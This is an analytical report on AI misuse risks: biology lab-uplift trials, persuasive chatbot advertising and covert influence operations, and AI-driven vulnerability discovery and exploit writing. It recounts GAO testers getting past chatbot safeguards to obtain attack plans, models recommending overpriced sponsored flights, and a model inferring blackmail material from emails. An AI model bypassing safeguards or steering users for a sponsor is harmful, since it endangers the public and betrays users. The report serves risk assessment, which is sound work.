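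Such trials are recent in biology. According to Kapoor and colleagues, an early one in 2024 by RAND, an American research institute, found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. The trial tested only planning, and the models it used are now obsolete.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. If lack of knowledge was what limited novices, access to such a model should have made them much more capable. Two teams tested this in different settings and got very different results.

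*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) covers only work that people can do at a computer. In the study, 57 novices attempted eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as well as they could have. The design was only partly randomised. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47 worked in a single condition.

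Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. They gave 77 of them the internet and AI models with the usual safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 the internet alone. The participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The main measure was how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks.

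| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence, as forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the core sequence, in fact | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The forecasts that Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* came from 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but four people with AI finished the sequence, compared with five without it.

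The trial had only nine successes, too few to detect a moderate effect reliably. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The confidence interval for the main result ranges from a success rate with AI about a quarter of the rate without it to one 2.6 times as high. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. The models of mid-2025 probably gave novices some help in the laboratory, but much less than they gave at a computer.

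Many readers took the result as evidence for a barrier of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain through laboratory work and can't easily learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found another cause. One task included choices that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the participants with AI as getting the first of these choices right. According to the notebooks, only 29 began their final attempt with a workable combination of choices, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41 per cent, compared with the 21 per cent implied by the earlier count.

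The 29 may have been the more able participants, so 41 per cent could overstate how well the others would have done with better advice. Still, the finding is a reason to expect newer models to help more, because bad advice is an obstacle that better models can remove. The reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that inexperience is a poor safeguard because the simplest routes to biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. This is a judgement from experienced scientists, and repeating the trial with current models would test it better.

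Novices may also be the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice, so their trial is a weak test of this idea.

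### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to obtain attack plans. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that two of the products produced information for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. Safeguards reacted in all four cases, but the investigators got past them. They then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

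This is strong evidence that the threat is plausible. Four widely used products could produce attack plans that specialists considered feasible, and their safeguards at the time did not stop a persistent tester. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators tested each product once, so the results don't show how often an attempt would succeed. The companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

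The tests are much weaker evidence of marginal risk. GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" and says that the products assembled it within hours "rather than weeks or months". This implies a comparison with working without AI, but GAO's summary of its findings gives no result for testers who attempted the same plans that way. Investigators could safely make the comparison in a trial by randomly assigning testers to use a chatbot or only a search engine, then asking experts to rate the plans without knowing which group wrote them.

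Even a measured saving in planning time would cover only part of the scenario. Participants in the tests did not have to want to kill people, obtain the materials, build a working device, avoid detection or carry out the attack. ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, which is evidence that people with the motive use these tools. It also reports that users in Yemen tried to build missiles with the help of an AI company's model and failed.

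The effect of faster planning depends on where attackers now give up or fail. If weeks of research deter people who act on impulse, cutting the work to an afternoon could lead to more attempts. If most plots fail because someone notices the preparations or the device doesn't work, faster planning would change much less. Court records of failed plots might help settle this, since they sometimes show how long the planning took and what went wrong.

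## The persuasive advertising scenario

Advertisers have usually had to choose between showing one message to many people and paying someone to talk to each customer. Rogoff, who worked for Ranking Digital Rights, an organisation that scores technology companies on human rights, imagined software that would remove that choice. The essay, *Generative AI's Overlooked Risk*, came out soon after ChatGPT appeared. In it, an automated system would write advertisements, buy space for them, study the results and revise them. It could produce versions so cheaply that a campaign might target a single person and exploit that person's psychological weaknesses.

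A mechanism-level version needs a particular actor, so suppose that a lender sells expensive loans through an AI assistant:

1. The lender, or the platform that carries its ads, holds personal data about possible borrowers.
2. A model uses the data to tailor a message or conversation to each of them.
3. This changes their choices more than existing advertising does.
4. It reaches people at scale.
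5. They don't recognise it as persuasion.
6. They end up worse off.

The bottleneck is the labour of talking to people one at a time, which AI greatly reduces. A political campaign could follow the same steps to win votes.

### Personal data and ads in ChatGPT

The opening steps are easiest to check in ChatGPT, where OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service and it covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. It had 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

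According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the free tier and the cheap "Go" tier see ads matched to the topic of the conversation, their past chats and their reactions to earlier ads. Someone who asks about recipes, for example, might see an ad for meal kits. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) adds that whether the system uses anything beyond the current conversation depends on the user's country and settings. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the auction between advertisers.

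OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it labels ads and keeps them visually separate from the answers, and that advertisers never see users' chats. It said that during the test it would not show ads to users it believed to be under 18, or near topics such as health or politics. Fortune (2026) reported that Google had put ads in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, but as of January 2026 had kept them out of its Gemini chatbot app. Anthropic has promoted its assistant, Claude, as ad-free.

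The first premise therefore holds, although the platform, not the advertiser, has most of the data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) tells marketers that people explain their goals and constraints to ChatGPT instead of typing a few keywords. For example, a person looking for a loan might well mention a missed rent payment.

The second premise is only partly true. Choosing the most relevant of several finished ads is much weaker tailoring than writing a new ad for each person. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which are closer to the scenario. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an AI agent sponsored by a business. How much such an agent could tailor its pitch would depend on what information it had about the user at the start.

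### Personalisation, conversation and information

The third premise combines several claims, because a tailored conversation might persuade people by being personal, by being a conversation, or by giving them a lot of information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) separated these possibilities in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group.

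| What the researchers changed | Change in the persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, with GPT-4o | +2.94 |
| The same comparison, with GPT-4.5 | +3.60 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence instead of just "be persuasive" | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | +1.59 |
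| Personal information about the participant | +0.43 |

Personalisation added the least to persuasion. The researchers tried three methods, including giving the model a participant's own explanation of their opinion and training it on data with each person's age, gender and party. None added more than a percentage point. One likely reason is that a model learns about someone during the conversation anyway.

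In the phishing experiment at a German university, by contrast, personalised emails drew roughly twice as many clicks as generic ones. Personal details help a phishing email look as if it belongs in the recipient's inbox, but someone who is already talking to a chatbot doesn't need to be lured in. Advertisers also use personal data to decide whom to approach and when, for example by finding people who are short of money this week. That is a different skill from rewording an argument for them, and these experiments did not measure it.

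Information mattered more, and each additional checkable claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion across the different instructions the researchers gave the models. More information also brought more errors. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation, about 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have increased persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

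*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. AI shifted opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours researching them. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached, which suggests that its advantage comes from how much it can say.

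One of the experiments measured what people did with their money, which is what advertisers care about. After talking to an AI or a canvasser from a fundraising firm, 2,547 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group that had a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Of these results, this is the closest to a purchase, though people may be more willing to give away part of a small bonus than to sign a loan agreement.

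Most of the persuasive effect wears off. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later experiments, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This fading matters a great deal to a party that wants a vote next year, but less to a lender, who needs the effect to last only until the customer signs.

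The third premise makes a comparison with existing advertising, but these experiments compared AI only with a written message, a neutral chat or a human persuader. Existing advertising also has harms. Rogoff cites journalists who managed to buy Facebook ads that promoted drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19. A lender's chatbot would add to the harm only if it were worse than the ads it replaced.

### Reaching an audience

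A company can pay to reach people with ads. OpenAI says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so a lender could reach a very large audience there, even though some users pay for a version without ads. Actors who hide their identity find it much harder to reach so many people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine covert political operations that used Claude, and rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One (confined to a single community on one platform) to Six.

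| Operation | What Claude helped with | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | Four |
| French advertising agency with political clients | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Turkish company's platform for influencing Malaysian voters | Voter targeting and about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
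| Four people producing content for Russian state media | Articles and text for broadcast | One post had about 2,000 views; some text went on air |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals and propaganda | Three |
| Supporter of a Bangladeshi opposition party | 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
| Network aligned with an Iranian opposition group | Impersonating an activist and profiling people in Iran | Two |
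| Kenyan marketer | Batches of 50 tweets posing as public opinion | One |
| Operator working for officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts and speeches for the UN | Three |

Most of this content drew little or no genuine engagement. It reached the most people where state media already had an audience, for example on FM radio in the Central African Republic. AI made the content in these operations easy to write, but the main obstacle was getting people to read it.

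The evidence is limited. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, stopped some of them before they could build an audience, and cannot directly see what happens to content after it leaves its service. Operations it never detected may have done better.

Two of the cases are directly relevant to advertising. The Kenyan marketer used the same template to promote retail brands, disguising a promotion as tweets from ordinary people and including a link in every fifth tweet. The network aligned with the Iranian opposition group came closest to the tailored conversation in the scenario. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise that AI was involved. The operators also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran from nearly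 52,000 archived messages. There is no evidence on whether any of this changed anyone's mind.

### Whether people notice

Whether users recognise an ad in a chatbot depends first on where it appears. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) distinguishes static advertisements, which sit beside the answer and look the same to everyone, from generative ones, which the model writes into the answer. If someone asks for the best running shoes under $100, a new brand could pay for the model to discuss its shoes alongside the established ones. A coding assistant could suggest a sponsor's software when a free program would do.

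OpenAI says that it runs only labelled ads that are separate from the answer. If it keeps that promise, the fifth premise mostly fails for ads in ChatGPT. Outsiders would struggle to check whether it does. Wu and Bao point out that a model's answers vary with the wording of the question and from one attempt to the next, so a regulator may be unable to reproduce a suspicious answer. They add that if a company trains its model on users' reactions to answers that contain ads, the model may go on favouring the advertised products after the sponsor's contract ends.

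In a 2025 study cited by *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging ads in chatbot answers, users often failed to recognise personalised ads and sometimes preferred answers with undisclosed advertising. In a survey for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 31 of 48 participants called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and two called them acceptable. Several worried that they would not notice hidden ads. The survey is too small to show how common these attitudes are.

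Models will often promote a sponsor's product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test of 23 leading models in which most of them, with mild encouragement from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Users can counter this by asking for a table. A prompt of about thirty tokens (word fragments) that did so cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, on average, in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But users are unlikely to ask for a table unless they already suspect a problem or prefer that format.

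A label may not be enough either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite evidence that marking messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. That label shows what wrote the message, not who paid for it, so a "sponsored" label might work better. In the researchers' own experiments, participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

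### Paid attention and rival persuaders

Participants in these experiments were paid, and most people would not otherwise choose to debate public policy with a chatbot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that conversations like theirs, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. The number of people who take part can easily matter more than the effect on each of them. Suppose a conversation is one and a half times as persuasive as a written ad, which is about what the 2025 experiments found, but only one in twenty of the people who would read the ad will have the conversation. The written ad then has about thirteen times the total effect of the conversations.

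Some evidence weakens this objection. In the 2025 experiments, participants could stop after two turns and still receive their fee, but they continued for an average of seven. Effects that last for months are also hard to explain as inattentive answers or attempts to please the researchers. And people already bring their shopping decisions to AI assistants without being paid. The objection is therefore strong against political persuasion by chatbot but weaker against commercial persuasion, at least when the persuasion is part of an answer the user asked for. It still applies to a labelled ad beside the answer, which users may only glance at, and to a sponsored agent, which persuades only those who click.

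The other objection is that rival persuaders may cancel each other out. If two phone companies both use persuasive AI, each may win back the customers it loses to the other. Cheap persuasion might even help small charities compete with large ones. The experiments don't test this, since each conversation had only one persuader. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reply that the richest actors may get the best systems, and that even with equal access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions their models argue for.

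Another problem in commerce is that rivals often agree on the main point. Ten competing lenders may cancel out each other's claims about who has the best rate, but all ten are arguing for borrowing. Companies have little reason to sponsor an agent that recommends spending less. A regulator or charity might, but with a far smaller budget. It is more plausible that competing claims cancel out in an election, where each side has a direct interest in rebutting the other, although a voter who hears from only one side's chatbot gets no rebuttal.

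### When lawful advertising is misuse

Misuse need not be illegal, so a literal reading of the term would cover any AI-written ad that sells someone a disappointing product. A usable definition must distinguish persuasion, which gives people reasons they can assess, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement.

One test is whether the ad would still work if the customer knew who had paid for it and why the system had shown it to them. An ad for a meal kit beside a recipe passes easily. The recommendation for the flight at twice the price would probably fail, because few travellers would follow it if they knew about the sponsor. A lender's offer might also fail if the lender timed it for the evening after someone had asked the assistant about gambling losses, even if everything in it was true.

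An openly sponsored agent that makes dozens of claims in a few minutes is a harder case. The unrestricted AI in the 2026 experiments made about 37 per conversation. Each claim gives the customer some reason to buy, but nobody can check 37 of them during a chat. The customer might come away better informed, or might give in because there were so many claims. Much depends on how accurate the claims are and whether the offer is still open the next day, after the customer has had time to check them.

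Intention can also be unclear. Rogoff describes an earlier automated system at Facebook that discriminated by race and gender when doing so increased engagement with ads. Such discrimination is an accident if the advertiser doesn't know about it, but it becomes misuse if the advertiser sees it in the results and continues anyway.

Even when the intention is clear, someone has to show that customers lost out. Wu and Bao suggest a way to measure this for ads inside answers. They compare the usefulness, *U*, of the answer with the ad to that of the answer the user would otherwise have received:

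$$U(\text{answer with ad}) \geq \alpha \cdot U(\text{answer without ad}), \quad 0 < \alpha \leq 1$$

If α is 0.9, the ad may make the answer up to a tenth less useful. Choosing α means deciding how much worse an answer may be in return for a free service, and customers and advertisers would probably choose different values.

The last premise, that people end up worse off, has the weakest support. The persuasion experiments measured changes in opinions and donations, which don't necessarily leave people worse off. A sponsored agent might, for example, lead a borrower to a cheaper loan than the one they already had. The flight test does involve a clear loss, but it measured only what models recommended, not what travellers bought.

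OpenAI is in a good position to find out, because it already offers advertisers tools for tracking purchases that follow an ad. It could randomly send half the people who click on an ad to a sponsored agent and the other half to an ordinary web page, then compare what the two groups paid, what they returned and how often they complained. For loans, the comparison would have to run long enough to include missed payments.

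## The vulnerability discovery scenario

Stealing a customer database or locking a hospital's network clearly harms people, while harm from persuasive advertising is much harder to show. The doubts about software attacks are about how much AI helps attackers find vulnerabilities and whether defenders can fix them first.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do something its owner doesn't want, such as hand over a list of passwords. An *exploit* is a working method for using the flaw, usually a piece of code. A *patch* is a correction that the program's developers release and its users install. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the developers don't yet know about, so no patch exists. Even after the developers release a patch, attackers can use the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

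Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe a suitable threat actor: an established cybercrime group that can already run ransomware attacks but has limited money and staff. It wants profit and doesn't mind who the victims are. The scenario has five parts:

1. A model finds a vulnerability in a program.
2. The group, with or without the model's help, turns it into a working exploit.
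3. The exploit reaches computers that still run the flawed version.
4. The group makes money from what it finds or controls there.
5. Defenders don't fix the flaw in time to prevent this.

The bottleneck has been the skilled labour in the first two steps. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to this threat, but they relied on assumptions about attackers and defenders that are now open to question.

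### From known flaws to working exploits

The benchmark *CyberGym* (2025) tested AI agents on 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. An agent received a program's code and a description of the flaw, and had to write a test that triggered it. The best combinations of agent and model succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. This task was easier than the first step of the scenario, because the agent knew what to look for. It also stopped short of the second step, because triggering a flaw may only crash the program. But the agents also found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities (zero-days).

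In May 2025 Carlini, Nasr and colleagues wrote that models were not yet good at finding zero-days in popular software. This was out of date by 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Its discoveries included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model one evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning.

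The largest improvement was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two academic benchmarks that confirmed the change.

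| Benchmark | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (2025) | The code and a description of a known flaw | The best agents triggered about 20% of 1,507 flaws |
| ExploitBench (2026) | A flawed version of the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the patch | Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 of 41 cases |
| ExploitGym (2026) | The code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 cases within two hours; Opus 4.6 did so in 15 |

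Both of the newer benchmarks start from a known flaw, so they test only the second step. The ExploitGym runs also had some standard protections switched off. Mythos Preview failed to exploit some flaws it had found itself. It discovered a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. But Carlini, Cheng and colleagues thought it would be difficult to turn the flaw into a working exploit.

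Mythos Preview had nearly saturated the older benchmarks, so researchers needed broader ones. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026) introduced a successor built from 920 vulnerabilities, in which an agent must find the flaw, show that it is real and write the patch.

By late 2026, the strongest evidence came from software in everyday use. In October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by most websites, released emergency patches for two flaws that could let a stranger take control of a web server. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the PHP team had known about one of the flaws since 2024 but knew of no way to use it for a takeover. Reviews using AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI led to reports that showed how serious it was. For that flaw, AI contributed more to the second step of the scenario than to the first.

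### Why cheap checking rewards repeated attempts

A model that usually fails can still be very useful to an attacker if failed attempts waste few resources. The Mythos Preview researchers ran many copies of the model at once and gave each a different file. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. A standard tool called AddressSanitizer detects memory errors by reporting when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. That report confirms the flaw is real, even if the model's reasoning was confused. The researchers had earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, and all were genuine.

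If each run has a probability *p* of finding a serious flaw, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With *p* at half a per cent, a single run will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 runs have a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. The cost depends on how someone tells the successes from the failures. Suppose each run costs $20 and, without an automatic check, an expert paid $100 an hour needs two hours to examine each report. If every run ends in a plausible report, the runs cost $20,000 and the checking costs $200,000. An automatic check removes almost all of the checking cost.

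The actual search of OpenBSD took 1,000 runs, cost under $20,000 and found the 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

More runs don't help find flaws that every copy of the model misses. Many kinds of flaw also can't be confirmed automatically. When Carlini, Nasr and colleagues had an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, examine 200 browser extensions (small programs that add features to a web browser), it flagged 54 as vulnerable. They had to check all 54 by hand and found that only 19 were vulnerable.

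An attacker can test an exploit repeatedly on a private copy of the program, so automatic checking helps with the second step too. It helps less with the third, because a failed attack on a live system may crash the system or alert its owner, and the attacker may get only one attempt.

### Small targets and tailored blackmail

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues explain why cheaper attacks would change who gets attacked. They use a simple model of an attack's value to a criminal:

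$$\text{value} = (\text{profit per victim} \times \text{number of victims}) - \text{cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit}$$

A program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with ten million, but not a thousand times easier, so criminals concentrate on popular software. So do the researchers who look for flaws to fix them. Obscure programs may contain many flaws that are easy to find because nobody has had a reason to look.

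Suppose an extension has 1,000 users and a criminal could make an average of $1 from each. If an expert would charge $5,000 to find a flaw and build the exploit, the criminal would lose $4,000. If a model could do the same work for $100, the criminal would make $900.

The 200 extensions tested this idea, since each had fewer than 1,000 users. Running the model on all of them cost $270 and revealed three high-severity vulnerabilities, or one for every $90. That figure excludes the hours of manual checking and the cost of building exploits, which the model could not do. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues concluded that the attack was possible but still too expensive to be worthwhile. They emailed the developers about the flaws, but only one replied and released a patch. Small programs may therefore stay vulnerable long after someone finds a flaw.

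AI can also raise the profit per victim by making it cheap to tailor blackmail to each one. To test whether a model could find suitable secrets, the researchers used about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails together and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. It worked out from one man's emails that a woman he discussed groceries with was probably his wife, and that he was having an affair with a colleague. A keyword search would probably have missed the affair, which the model could infer from the emails together without an explicit mention in any one of them.

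Processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars, and no other model tested could reliably find the affair. Searching for passwords was simpler and cheaper. An ordinary tool for detecting sensitive data found about 300 for $1.50, but slightly more than 30 per cent of what it flagged was wrong. Language models found over 600 for $60 to $100, with fewer than 5 per cent wrong. The extra cost would be worthwhile if a criminal could get more than about 40 cents for each password.

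Price is the weakest part of the researchers' argument that there is no need to worry yet. GPT-4o mini was already better at finding the passwords than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. A similar fall in price would bring the cost of searching for secrets to tens of dollars for all 150 people.

The demonstration is weaker evidence that the blackmail would be profitable. The emails are over twenty years old, and people now send fewer passwords by email. The collection has also long been public, so the model's training data may have included parts of it. After finding a secret, a criminal still has to contact the victim, make the threat believable, and collect the money without being caught, and the experiment covered none of these steps.

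### What attackers have used AI for

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, arranged by purpose, from researching a target to damaging it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses it to classify 13,873 observations of malicious activity by 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from Claude between March 2025 and March 2026.

Most of the account holders used AI to prepare for attacks. The holders of 69 per cent of the accounts had Claude help them develop tools, chiefly malicious software, and 84 per cent sought help with avoiding detection. Only 6.5 per cent used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network, and they had some of the highest risk scores.

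The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The rating combines the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, so a case can rate highly even if no attack succeeded. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and the data exclude anyone who used another company's model or ran one privately.

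Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse argues that AI poses a greater risk across a whole attack than in exploit development alone. Its account of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, supports this. Most intrusions by the group's suspected affiliates began with stolen passwords or access keys, so the attackers often didn't need a new vulnerability. AI helped them look for those keys, understand unfamiliar systems and extract the data. After breaking into one software provider, an affiliate took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A scenario limited to zero-days would not have covered this kind of AI use. The argument also fits estimates from Google's security experts, who attributed only about a third of an average attack's cost to preparing the malicious program.

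Other cases in the report do involve new vulnerabilities. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used AI agents to search security products and network devices for flaws, even while the operators were away. One search found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also tried to break into similar devices belonging to several governments, though its hands-on intrusions were all against targets in China.

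A lone French-speaking hacktivist came closer to completing the scenario, but for political reasons rather than profit. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for building websites, and gained administrator access to at least four sites.

None of the cyberattacks in the report involved Mythos-class models, so the hacktivist's success is evidence of what attackers could do with weaker, generally available models. The balance between exploit development and the other stages may shift as stronger models spread. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months.

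### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Defenders can run the same searches. Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to selected companies and maintainers of important software so they could look for flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

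The hard part is fixing the vulnerabilities the models find, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of its own searches of open-source projects.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
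| Reported to the software's developers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic says human review is the slowest step on its side. Developers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws, though the true share may be higher because they sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. A released patch may take much longer to reach users. Some reports may be mistaken, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an outside check.

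In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that developers had patched so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic says it is withholding the details because they would help attackers while the flaws remain open. It publishes coded fingerprints of its findings, which outsiders can later compare with the full reports. The comparison will show that Anthropic had the findings when it said it did, but for now outsiders can't judge how serious the unpublished ones are.

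In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to timing, because developers normally have 90 days before it publishes a flaw. But it also reported that some maintainers had asked it to slow down, and that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Companies that own their code can patch faster. In the first three weeks after the release of a product that scans a company's own software, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

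A patch is also harder to check than an exploit, because it has to close the hole without breaking anything that depends on the old behaviour, while an exploit only has to work once, on a machine the attacker has chosen to test. This stalled the PHP team's work for months. Every fix they considered for the flaw they knew about risked breaking existing websites, slowing them down or forcing changes on many other developers. After the AI-assisted report arrived on 11 August 2026, the security team made the fix its top priority, but the patches still took until 21 October.

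Several groups, including OpenAI and two security companies, found the same flaws before the patches were ready. Scribner's *Black October* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that, to its knowledge, AI found them before attackers did. That may be right, but the lead was short. EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted exploit four days before the patches but couldn't tell whether it would have worked.

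Releasing a patch also lets attackers compare the old and new versions to see what changed. One distributor published the PHP fix a few hours early, and the PHP Foundation complained that attackers could study it while everyone else was waiting. The security firm Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch, and PHP's developers no longer issue updates for versions older than 8.2. The last part of the scenario, that defenders don't fix the flaw in time, is therefore very plausible for a large share of targets. Even so, Scribner reported the day after the release that many organisations had so far avoided massive harm.

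Carlini, Cheng and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, which also alarmed people at first but later became a standard way for developers to find flaws in their own code. The comparison is reasonable for Firefox, whose developers can search each version for flaws before releasing it, but much less convincing for a browser extension whose author doesn't respond to emails about flaws.

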